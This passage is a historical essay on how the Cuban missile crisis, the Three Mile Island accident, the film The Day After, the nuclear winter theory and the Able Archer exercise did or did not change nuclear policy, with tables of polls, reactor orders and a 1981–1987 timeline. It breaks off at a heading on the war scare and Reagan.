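Goodby's recollections conflict with Bidgood's reading of Kennedy. Goodby thought Kennedy had "no real interest" in arms control on taking office and supported the test ban largely because he admired Macmillan. But Goodby did not work in the White House, and Kennedy's actions before October 1962 fit Bidgood's account better. Kennedy reopened the test-ban talks within weeks of his inauguration, reduced the American demand for inspections and backed the new disarmament agency. If Goodby is still right, the belief that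 mattered was Macmillan's, which also predated the crisis.

Bidgood's explanation works less well for Khrushchev. The United States proposed a test ban that exempted underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, under two presidents, and he rejected it each time. Kennedy's convictions cannot explain why Khrushchev accepted one in 1963. The eight months after the crisis were also not quite as uneventful as she suggests, because Khrushchev offered inspections in the second month after refusing any for a year.

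Khrushchev had several reasons to change his mind, and fear after Cuba was only one. His quarrel with China was becoming an open break, and Harriman thought he wanted the test ban treaty to isolate the Chinese government, which was determined to test a bomb. Kennedy had similar hopes and told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet Union would consider joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev did not take up the suggestion. Soviet leaders also worried about a West German bomb. The historian James Cameron explains the treaty mainly through the long dispute over Berlin and Germany and the spread of nuclear technology, which is a version of the state-interests explanation. Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022) adds that Nehru and the non-nuclear countries had wanted a ban since 1954, that the nuclear powers had never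 been keen on one, and that the crisis produced a temporary overlap of interests.

These causes are hard to separate because the crisis affected some of the others. Chinese leaders accused Khrushchev of cowardice for withdrawing the missiles, which made the quarrel worse and left him with less to lose from an agreement with Washington. The crisis probably brought the treaty forward, perhaps as much by changing Khrushchev's position among his allies as by frightening him.

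### More missiles

Both superpowers built more nuclear weapons after the crisis, which suggests that their leaders had not learned restraint in general. The American stockpile grew by almost 16 per cent between 1962 and 1968, while the number of Soviet warheads nearly tripled (Bidgood 2022). The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 and more than a thousand by the end of the decade. Kuznetsov reportedly told John McCloy, who was negotiating the details of the withdrawal from Cuba, that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again.

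The missile build-up, like the treaty, may not have originated with the crisis. The Soviet government had ordered development of the R-36, one of the main missiles in the build-up, in the spring of 1962, and Kennedy's large missile programme dated from 1961. In both countries, the crisis seems to have strengthened existing plans for weapons and arms control.

Leaders also drew two opposite lessons from the crisis. Ronald Reagan said in 1983 that the Soviets had "blinked" over Cuba because the United States had about eight times as many nuclear weapons, and he used the story to justify a military build-up. Bidgood draws on this example to warn that a president who thinks stronger forces prevent nuclear war may respond to the next close call by building more of them. She therefore argues that people who want arms control should put more effort into electing leaders who already value it than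 into waiting for an event to change leaders' minds.

### A ban that moved the tests out of sight

The treaty did stop the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from testing in the open air, which benefited public health. Burr and Montford cite a tentative American government estimate that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Strontium levels in milk and children's teeth fell after the mid-1960s.

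Testing did not slow down much. After the treaty, the United States carried out roughly 700 more nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and the Soviet Union nearly 500 before 1990, in each case more than in all the years before the treaty. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, the treaty bars countries from letting radioactive debris from underground tests leave their territory, but Burr found that gases and particles from both countries' tests sometimes crossed borders. The two governments avoided publicly criticising each other over these possible breaches. This was effective issue containment, because hardly anyone else had the instruments to detect the leaks.

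The partial ban plausibly closed the window on a full one. Fallout, which laboratories could measure in milk, had kept testing in the news for nine years and given parents a personal reason to care about it. Once the fallout was gone, the remaining argument for a full ban was that it would slow the arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons, a benefit that could not be measured in the same way. SANE lost members and turned much of its attention to the war in Vietnam. In return for their support, the Chiefs also secured a promise of continued underground testing for the weapons laboratories, so the treaty strengthened the people most likely to oppose a full ban.

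However, a full ban was probably not available in 1963. Khrushchev would accept no more than three inspections and then lost interest even in those, and the Senate would very likely have rejected three. Holding out for a better treaty would have meant more fallout, with no obvious way to resolve the disagreement that had blocked the talks since 1959. It seems that the window for a full ban had closed by the spring and that the partial treaty then made it harder to reopen.

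Officials kept pursuing a comprehensive nuclear test ban. In a July 1978 letter published by Burr, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and the director of the disarmament agency told President Carter that such a ban was central to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments did not finish negotiating a treaty until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

Tests that people could see or measure kept causing trouble for the governments that conducted them. France refused to sign the 1963 treaty and exploded about 50 bombs in the atmosphere over the South Pacific, starting in the mid-1960s. Australia and New Zealand, which were downwind, took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. France held its last atmospheric test the following year, then tested underground in the Pacific until 1996.

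## How much did Three Mile Island change nuclear policy?

The argument over fallout in the 1950s left many Americans afraid of radiation, and some of them later turned against nuclear power stations. By the mid-1970s the United States had a national anti-nuclear movement, best known for demanding a moratorium on building reactors. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, overheated and partly melted. The movement had predicted such an accident for years, but it did not get its moratorium. The accident changed how companies ran their reactors and how the government inspected them much more than it changed whether the country had reactors at all.

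### An open valve

Water cools a reactor's core, which holds the fuel. At four in the morning, the pumps stopped in a separate loop of pipes that carried heat away from this water. Pressure rose and opened a relief valve. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down as designed, but the fuel kept producing heat. The valve should have closed after about ten seconds, but it stuck open, and the core's cooling water began to escape.

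*Three Mile Island* (Walker 2004), a history sponsored by the federal nuclear regulator, explains why the operators didn't realize that the valve was still open. A light in the control room showed only whether current was going to the valve to open it. The light was off while more than a hundred others were flashing, and the operators assumed that the valve had closed.

Emergency pumps came on after two minutes and could have replaced all the lost water. But the operators had no gauge for the water in the core, so they judged it from the level in a connected tank, which was rising because water was flowing through it towards the open valve. They had been trained never to let that tank fill up, so they switched off one emergency pump and cut back the other. Later they stopped the main coolant pumps, which were shaking violently, and the top of the core was soon out of the water.

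At 6:22 a supervisor who had just arrived suspected the valve was open and had operators close a backup valve. By then more than a third of the cooling water had escaped. About half the core melted, although nobody knew this until engineers examined the wreckage in the mid-1980s.

Almost the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open there in September 1977, and the operators turned off their emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and one of the operators found the open valve after 22 minutes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that a senior engineer at Babcock and Wilcox wrote a memorandum 13 months before the accident urging the company to send operators clear instructions, but the company sent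 none before the accident.

James Creswell, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, was also worried about Davis-Besse. In early March 1979 he took his concerns to two of the agency's commissioners. On 29 March, the day after the accident at Three Mile Island, one of them asked the staff for a report.

### Five days of confusion

Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, first told reporters that the accident was not serious. Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor passed on similar assurances that morning, then complained in the afternoon that the company had misled him. On Friday 30 March, NRC officials near Washington mistook a radiation reading taken directly above the plant for one at ground level and recommended an evacuation. After hours of conflicting advice, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and pre-school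 children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left the area, far more than he had advised to leave.

Over the weekend, NRC experts feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode. They were mistaken, because the bubble contained no free oxygen and could not burn. On Monday Harold Denton, the agency's representative at the plant, told reporters that his concern was "diminishing", but he did not mention the error. Officials also underestimated the damage to the reactor. Walker thinks Thornburgh would have ordered a full evacuation, perhaps out to twenty miles, if anyone had known that the core had melted.

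Very little dangerous material escaped. The core contained about 64 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, which can cause thyroid cancer, but fewer than 20 reached the open air. Much larger amounts of radioactive gas escaped, but these gases do not build up in the body. The U.S. Department of Energy estimates that the roughly two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 100 to 125 a year from natural sources there. Federal scientists predicted roughly one extra cancer death among people within fifty miles. Most later studies found no effect on cancer rates, though in 1997 a University of North Carolina team linked the accident to leukaemia and lung cancer.

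By chance, the film *The China Syndrome* had prepared the public to expect a much worse accident. The thriller, about a utility that covers up a near-disaster at its reactor, had opened in more than six hundred cinemas on 16 March. Its title came from an engineers' joke about a molten core sinking through the earth towards China. In one scene, a physicist says that a meltdown could make an area "the size of Pennsylvania" uninhabitable. Reporters constantly compared the accident with the film. The accident happened so soon after the premiere that nobody can say how much of the alarm the film caused.

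### What the polls found

Walker gives several polls that asked about building more reactors before and after the accident.

| Poll and question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times–CBS: more nuclear plants | July 1977: 69% for, 21% against | April 1979: 46% for, 41% against |
| New York Times–CBS: a plant in your community | July 1977: 55% for, 33% against | April 1979: 38% for, 56% against |
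| Harris: more nuclear plants in the United States | October 1978: 57% for | April 1979: 52% for, 42% against |

The Harris poll shows a much smaller fall, and its earlier figure dates from only six months before the accident, so some of the drop in the other poll may have happened before March 1979. Even after the accident, 65 per cent of respondents in an April 1979 Gallup survey opposed closing all the reactors.

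Support recovered a little within a few months and then fell again, partly because the official investigation put the accident back in the news. The decline lasted, though Chernobyl soon reinforced it. In an ABC News–Washington Post poll in May 1986, 78 per cent of respondents opposed building more reactors, but 54 per cent opposed shutting down the existing ones.

### The Kemeny report and the regulator

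Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The White House avoided appointing people with strong views for or against nuclear power. The commission reported at the end of October that the equipment had been good enough to keep the accident minor "except for human failures". Operators had shallow training and confusing procedures. The commission's harshest criticism was of the belief behind these faults, held throughout the industry and the NRC, that reactors were already safe enough. It did not say whether the country should keep building reactors.

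Carter's staff fully accepted 38 of the 44 recommendations. They opposed the most drastic recommendation, which would have replaced the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commissioners, appointed a new chairman and sought more power for that office. A separate inquiry that the NRC had paid for called the agency "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all".

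The NRC installed direct telephone lines to every plant, tightened the licensing of senior operators, and set up an office to study faults at working reactors, so that warning signs like the earlier incident at Davis-Besse would be noticed. In August 1980 it ruled that no new reactor could get an operating licence without an adequate emergency plan. State and local governments would prepare for direct exposure to radiation within about ten miles of a plant and for contaminated food within about fifty.

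Parts of a reform program existed in March 1979, though nobody had a complete one ready. In 1977 an engineer named Carlyle Michelson had described how the water level in the tank connected to the reactor could mislead operators, and Babcock and Wilcox and the NRC had both received drafts of his report. Also in 1977, the NRC had begun stationing inspectors permanently at plants, and it sped this up after the accident. In December 1978 a joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had recommended the ten-mile and fifty-mile emergency planning zones. These proposals came from engineers and officials rather than campaigners, and the NRC could adopt most of them without a vote in Congress.

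The Kemeny report probably gets too much credit for the policy changes that followed Three Mile Island. An NRC task force had issued its own urgent recommendations by August, and the agency was already acting on some of them when the Kemeny commission reported.

### The industry's own inspectors

The utilities moved quickly too. In April their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, took the initiative in forming a committee of eight senior executives to direct the industry's response, according to an account published by the National Academies. An NRC note describes a meeting on 17 August at which the industry explained its plans for a new institute to monitor operating problems and train utility staff and executives. The plans for what became the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) were therefore presented ten weeks before the Kemeny report, although INPO is often described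 as a result of that report.

The executives had realised that one badly run plant could ruin all of them. They also hoped to keep the NRC from getting too involved in how they managed their companies. INPO opened in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million. It inspects plants, rates them and puts pressure on the executives of those that do badly, a method one scholar called "management by embarrassment". In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's board until it replaced the company's top managers.

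Reactors ran more reliably after the accident. They had produced 50 to 60 per cent of their possible output in the 1970s and reached about 70 per cent a decade later. Emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation doses also fell after the mid-1980s. The NRC and INPO were both pushing for these improvements, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed. Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO, but Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several new reactor companies are reluctant to join.

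No plan for INPO seems to have existed before the accident. But the utilities already had a trade association, money and executives who could commit their companies, and they used these to design INPO in about five months. That fits the prepared-advocates hypothesis, although the advocates were the industry's leaders. The accident also had effects abroad, including guidelines from the International Atomic Energy Agency on handling reactor accidents and, after Chernobyl, a worldwide counterpart to INPO.

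### The moratorium that failed

Opponents of nuclear power were better prepared than anyone else. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader had jointly called for a moratorium in January 1973. The board of the Sierra Club, a much larger environmental organisation, voted for one in 1974. In 1976 opponents put restrictions on nuclear power on the ballot in seven states but lost in all of them, by two to one in California. Two years later 63 per cent of Montana voters approved strict limits, though the state had no reactors.

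When the accident came, opponents of nuclear power had a simple proposal, experienced organisers and a famous spokesman. On 6 May at least 65,000 people marched in Washington, the largest protest against nuclear power the country had seen. A proposal that the Kemeny commission recommend a moratorium on new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of its members. The House of Representatives also voted down a six-month moratorium that autumn.

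Carter said in December that the country did not have "the luxury of abandoning nuclear power or imposing a lengthy moratorium". He supported the NRC's existing pause in licensing but wanted it to end within six months. Nader said the Kemeny report had "no teeth". In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, he also pointed out that the nuclear industry was relieved by it.

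The timing was bad for a moratorium because oil prices were rising, and by the summer of 1979 drivers were worried about finding petrol. The country had 72 working reactors and another 92 with construction permits, and its leaders were reluctant to give up that much electricity. The anti-nuclear movement was also divided. Nader wanted to close every plant, while the Union of Concerned Scientists had favoured tight restrictions and a gradual phase-out.

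Opponents did gain from the new rule on emergency plans. Members of Congress had warned that it would let a state or county block a reactor by refusing to plan for an evacuation. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that no evacuation plan would work and refused to take part in one. The Shoreham plant there was finished but never went into commercial service.

### What witnesses told Congress

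Birkland's counts of congressional testimony suggest that the accident changed the national argument less than one might expect. Of 1,390 witnesses who testified on nuclear power from 1977 to 1990, 83 per cent spoke about no particular accident, compared with 61 per cent for oil spills. More defenders than critics of existing nuclear policy addressed specific accidents, the reverse of the pattern after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

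Birkland's explanation is partly that the harm was hard to see. An oil spill leaves dead birds on a beach, but the damage at Three Mile Island was inside a concrete building, and experts disagreed about whether anyone outside would ever fall ill. The nuclear debate also already had two entrenched camps, and each fitted the accident into arguments it had been making for years. Walker writes that the accident "offered substantial support for both". Critics could say that a serious accident had happened after all, while defenders could say that the building had contained it, which may be why they were so willing to bring it up.

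Testimony is a narrow measure, however. Committees choose most of their witnesses, and a witness who asks for better-trained operators may be thinking of Three Mile Island without naming it. The NRC wrote its new rules outside Congress, and the utilities created INPO without legislation. Birkland's figures are good evidence that the accident did not break the deadlock in Congress, but they would not reflect most of what changed at the plants.

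### Did the accident end reactor building?

Walker's figures for reactor orders, shown here for selected years, make it hard to accept the common belief that Three Mile Island stopped the construction of American reactors.

| Years | Reactors ordered by US utilities |
|---|---|
| 1955–1965 | 22 |
| 1966–1968 | 68 |
| 1971 | 23 |
| 1972 | 39 |
| 1973 | 44 |
| 1975–1978 | 11 |

Reactor orders collapsed about five years before the accident. The 1973 oil embargo raised the price of fuel and worsened inflation, which made borrowing expensive, and the recession that followed slowed growth in demand for electricity. Plans for reactors were hit harder than plans for coal plants because reactors cost more to build. By late 1975 utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. In March 1978 *Business Week* wrote that the industry might "collapse altogether" within ten years.

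Construction costs were rising as well. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated in 1981 that the cost of building nuclear capacity, after inflation, had more than doubled between 1971 and 1978.

The accident worsened the nuclear industry's existing problems. The NRC's new requirements significantly raised the cost of plants under construction, and the licensing pause delayed some that were nearly finished. Utilities also learned how expensive an accident could be. The clean-up took more than a decade and cost about $1 billion, and the undamaged reactor next door stayed shut until October 1985. By early 1985 utilities had cancelled 28 more plants, some of them almost complete. But electricity demand was still weak, interest rates were high and some of the construction work was very poor, so it is hard to say how many of these cancellations the accident caused.

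*Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015) counts 237 reactor orders from 1965 to 1978 and 97 cancellations, though other counts of cancellations exceed 120. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973.

The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) quotes a 1989 review by John Ahearne, whom Carter had made chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after the accident. Ahearne listed the reasons for nuclear power's decline as too little growth in demand, rising costs, bad management and growing public opposition. Three Mile Island contributed to the public opposition and to some of the costs. It may also have prevented a revival in the 1980s, though high interest rates and slow growth in demand would have made one unlikely anyway.

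Utilities continued to finish reactors they had started before the accident. The number in operation rose from 72 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. The NRC did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012.

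## Did The Day After and nuclear winter turn Reagan toward arms reduction?

In 1979 Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures, saw *The China Syndrome*, the thriller that reporters compared with Three Mile Island. It inspired him to make a drama about nuclear war, *The Day After*, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. Three weeks before the broadcast, the astronomer Carl Sagan had told the public that smoke from a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter". Between Sagan's warning and the broadcast, a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed at least some Soviet commanders.

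Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 promising to build up American forces. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. In December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles. David Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, credits the events of autumn 1983, including the film, with "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". The dates fit that view poorly, because the core of the treaty was an offer Reagan had made in 1981.

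| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 1981 | Reagan proposes the "zero option" for medium-range missiles |
| 12 June 1982 | Huge rally in New York for a nuclear freeze |
| 23 March 1983 | Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for defences against missiles |
| 4 May 1983 | The House of Representatives passes a weakened freeze resolution |
| 1 September 1983 | A Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people |
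| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* at Camp David |
| 30–31 October 1983 | Sagan announces nuclear winter |
| 7–11 November 1983 | Able Archer practises the release of nuclear weapons |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts *The Day After* |
| 23 November 1983 | Soviet negotiators walk out of the talks on medium-range missiles |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan's conciliatory speech |
| 11 March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
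| 11–12 October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Reykjavik |
| 8 December 1987 | They sign the INF Treaty |

### The zero option

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to replace its old medium-range missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile and carried three warheads. In December 1979 NATO governments decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and to offer negotiations in the meantime. Some would be Pershing II ballistic missiles, and the rest slower cruise missiles. By the autumn of 1981 hundreds of thousands of people had protested against the plan in Bonn, London and other European cities.

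On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and two older types of missile. West German Social Democrats had already discussed the idea. Its main champion in Washington was Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense and a deep sceptic of arms control. The offer asked Soviet leaders to destroy hundreds of working missiles in return for American ones that had not yet been deployed. Secretary of State Alexander Haig thought it unrealistic, and some of the officials behind it expected Moscow to refuse, which it did. A refusal would still help them, because European governments could then blame the Soviet Union for the new missiles.

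### The freeze campaign

Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, had written a rival proposal in 1980 for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It was simple enough to print on a ballot paper, and careless remarks by Reagan's own officials helped it win support. Thomas K. Jones of the Defense Department, for example, said that Americans could survive a nuclear war by digging holes and covering them with doors and dirt, given "enough shovels to go around".

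*Nuclear Freeze Issue*, an autumn 1982 television broadcast by The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, described that summer's New York rally as the largest demonstration in the country's history. A freeze resolution had come within two votes of passing the House, and in November the freeze won in eight of the nine states that voted on it. But a poll for TIME soon afterwards found that only 32 per cent of Americans saw the campaign as a genuine grass-roots movement, down from 38 per cent in June.

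Polls in 1982 found that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze, and that about as many doubted the Soviet Union would honour one. Members of Congress could therefore vote for the idea without committing themselves to much. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but its terms would have let a freeze lapse unless arms reductions followed. Three weeks later the House voted to fund the MX, a new intercontinental missile. The Senate rejected the freeze on 31 October, so the freeze movement's main proposal had already failed in Congress when *The Day After* aired.

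### A hundred million viewers

The film shows Soviet missiles destroying Kansas City and follows the survivors in Lawrence, Kansas, as they sicken and die. Deron Overpeck's *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (2012), the standard account of the film's reception, estimates the audience at about 100 million. The film reached 46 per cent of American homes with a television and 62 per cent of those with a set switched on. ABC had turned down the Defense Department's help because officials wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war. The network called the film apolitical, but its director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar".

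Freeze groups had months to prepare for *The Day After*, whereas most focusing events come as a surprise. They obtained advance copies, and from late summer the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, SANE and Physicians for Social Responsibility worked on a joint plan. They sent local organisers kits for viewing parties, wrote a manual for inexperienced speakers and set up local telephone numbers for viewers to call. Members of the physicians' group alone appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Another group, Ground Zero, handed out 200,000 viewing guides, according to *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, Jibreel Powell's 2023 master's thesis on the two media campaigns of that autumn.

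The organisers wanted to look like ordinary, patriotic citizens, and Ground Zero's deputy director suggested using the American flag as a symbol. A group that had licensed the number 800-NUCLEAR planned to advertise it during *The Day After*, but ABC refused to run the advertisement then or for 48 hours afterwards.

The White House also prepared for the broadcast. On 3 November 1983, Kevin Hopkins, who ran a White House policy information office, sent the presidential counsellor Edwin Meese a memorandum titled *The Day After* (Hopkins 1983). Hopkins had found the film powerful, and he warned supporters of a strong defence against attacking ABC or criticising the film's quality. He thought they should agree that nuclear war would be horrible and argue about how to prevent it. He attached a draft of a five-minute address for Reagan to give just before the broadcast. In it, Reagan would say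 that everything in the film could still happen under a nuclear freeze, and that the Soviet Union had turned down his offer to remove medium-range missiles from Europe.

Reagan did not give the address, but the administration followed much the same line. Secretary of State George Shultz went on ABC as soon as the film ended, agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said the administration wanted fewer weapons. The Reagan Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (1983) preserve the script that volunteers used to answer the White House telephones that night. The volunteers asked callers whether Reagan was "on the right track in trying to reduce the number of Nuclear Weapons", and even a supporter of the freeze might have said yes to that.

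Shultz skilfully contained the issue by accepting that the problem was real and presenting Reagan's existing policy as the solution. This left the freeze campaign little to argue against.

### What happened to the viewers

Many people expected the broadcast to change public opinion, so social scientists were ready to measure the effect. *Before and After "The Day After"* (William Adams, 1984) reports a national survey that used random telephone interviews on the evening of the broadcast, with 510 before the film and 418 after it. Support for a mutual freeze did not change, and neither did views on how likely or how destructive a nuclear war would be. The interviewers also asked whether a nuclear war was more likely under Reagan or under Walter Mondale, a Democratic candidate for president. The share who declined to name either man rose from 47 to 58 per cent.

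That shift helped Reagan. In *Before and after the day after*, a later article on the same surveys, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) compare it to the way people rally behind a president in a crisis. They put the audience at over 80 million, somewhat below Overpeck's figure. Given their sample sizes, the surveys could easily have missed a change of up to about five percentage points in support for the freeze, but they rule out the mass conversion that the organisers hoped for and conservatives feared.

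Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak asked different questions and found more change. *Fallout From The Day After* (1989) describes a household survey of the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more and were more likely to say they would do something to prevent it. They also felt less able to make a difference and had less desire to survive a nuclear war. Many of these changes appeared in people who had not watched, so the publicity probably caused some of them.

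In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) reviewed more than a dozen papers on the film and found no measurable effect on what people thought the government should do. One reason is that 77 per cent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, leaving few to persuade. The extra attention the film drew to nuclear war faded within several weeks. Some viewers telephoned anti-nuclear groups, but mostly to ask for information.

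Predictions of mass distress were wrong as well. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), a survey of parents the night after the broadcast, found that the film had not upset most children very much, and that it upset older ones more than younger ones. Hotlines for distraught viewers received few calls. Powell notes that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982, a year before the film aired.

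So the film probably did not put new pressure on Reagan through public opinion. If it influenced his policy, it most likely did so through his own reaction to it.

### What Reagan wrote about it

Reagan saw the film six weeks before the public did. In his diary for 10 October, published as *Diary Entry* (1983), he called it "very effective" and said it "left me greatly depressed". Accounts of his conversion often quote those words. His own reaction, he added, was that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war", which was already his policy.

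Reagan returned to the subject in his diary on 18 November, the day Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey briefed him on plans for nuclear war. He wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the United States should tell them, without being soft, that nobody intended one. He also thought the film showed why his administration should keep doing what it was doing. Gizmodo reads the diary as evidence that he thought the film supported his tough policy.

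There is some support for both readings. The film clearly upset Reagan, and it may have made him listen more closely to a briefing on war plans. But two days after the broadcast he told reporters that it "didn't say anything we didn't already know". He went ahead with the missiles in Europe, and the Soviet negotiators walked out the next day. Overpeck says Reagan also wanted faster work on SDI, and concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy.

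### Nuclear winter

The theory of nuclear winter began with observations of dust on Mars. In 1971 the spacecraft *Mariner 9* arrived during a planet-wide storm and measured a warm atmosphere above an unusually cold surface. Sagan and his colleagues concluded that the dust was absorbing sunlight before it reached the ground. They wondered whether volcanoes, asteroids or nuclear explosions could have the same effect on Earth.

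In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke might matter more than dust. Burning cities, forests and oil would produce huge amounts of dark soot, which absorbs sunlight well. As the sun heats the smoke, the air around it warms and rises. Smoke that gets above the rain clouds can stay there for months or years because rain can't wash it out. The ground below gets less sunlight and cools.

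Sagan worked with Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, and the group became known by their initials as TTAPS. They estimated that a 5,000-megaton war would cut sunlight at the ground to a few per cent of normal and lower inland temperatures to about −25°C. Crops would fail across the northern hemisphere. They also calculated that a 100-megaton attack on cities might cause severe cooling.

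Sagan planned the announcement carefully and hired the public relations firm Porter Novelli. Scientists reviewed the work at a private meeting in April 1983, and the team submitted its paper to the journal *Science*. Sagan's article appeared on 30 October in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, which Powell says had 80 million readers. The next day about 500 people attended a conference in Washington, with a satellite link to scientists in Moscow. *Science* published the paper on 23 December.

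This order of events brought more attention than a journal article would have, but the public heard the most frightening numbers before most scientists could check them. The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. It left out winds, seasons and the heat stored in the oceans, which would reduce the cooling. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much smaller temperature drops, which they compared to autumn. They still expected major crop failures, though probably not human extinction.

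Later models have strengthened part of the nuclear winter theory but made another part less certain. In 2007 a group led by Alan Robock of Rutgers University used a modern climate model to simulate the effects of 150 million tonnes of smoke, roughly the most that a war between the United States and Russia might produce. In the simulation, average global temperatures fell by 7 to 8°C and were still about 4°C below normal ten years later, because the heated smoke rose higher and lasted longer than early models allowed. In 2022 researchers using similar assumptions estimated that such a war could starve more than five billion people. Crop modellers at Pennsylvania State University calculated in 2025 that world maize production would fall by about 80 per cent in the worst case and by about 7 per cent after a regional war.

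All these estimates depend on how much smoke reaches the upper atmosphere. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, with little effect on the climate. A 2025 National Academies review found large uncertainties at every stage, from the amount of fuel in a modern city to the height of the smoke. The case for severe cooling is strong if cities burn as intensely as Robock's group assumes, but nobody has established that they would.

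Powell emphasises a weakness of nuclear winter as a campaign. *Parade* told its readers that civilisation was at risk and then, in a box headed "Something you can do", suggested that they write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Sagan made a more specific proposal to experts in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, where he argued for cutting the world's arsenals from around 50,000 warheads to between about 500 and 2,000, which he thought might be too few to cause a climatic catastrophe. Neither government adopted his target.

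Reagan knew about the theory. In a newspaper interview in February 1985 he compared nuclear winter with the cold summer that followed a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption. But he already believed that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and officials easily fitted the theory into his programme. Hopkins had told conservatives not to waste time disputing Sagan's findings, since a full-scale war would end civilisation anyway. In March 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter made deterrence and SDI more important. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the theory had been a great stimulus to him and his colleagues, but he was speaking long afterwards.

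### How dangerous was Able Archer?

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the steps leading up to nuclear war. The 1983 version came at a bad time. The Soviet Union had shot down the Korean airliner ten weeks earlier, its warning system had falsely reported American missiles that September, and Andropov was in hospital with kidney failure. The exercise also had new features, including a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American troops to Europe beforehand and aircraft that taxied out with realistic dummy warheads.

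Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, in an operation called RYaN. On 8 or 9 November the KGB told its stations abroad, wrongly, that American bases were on alert. Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on higher readiness. American records released in 2021 indicate that one Soviet air commander ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

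In 1990 an American intelligence advisory board reviewed the evidence, including about 100 interviews with officials, and concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* takes a similar view and calls the war scare the most dangerous period of the late Cold War.

The historian Simon Miles and others disagree. The available records of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, do not mention Able Archer. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then a senior officer on the general staff, later said that he could not remember it and had never thought war was imminent. Much of the original story came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He could report what Moscow told its spies to look for, but he had no direct knowledge of what the leaders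 believed.

The evidence does not show that Soviet leaders were about to attack, though some Politburo records are still secret and Andropov may have discussed the matter at his bedside. The better-supported worry is that an accident or a misunderstanding could have led to fighting among alert forces in Germany and Poland. American commanders probably reduced that risk by choosing not to raise their own alert in response.

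### Did the war scare change Reagan's mind?

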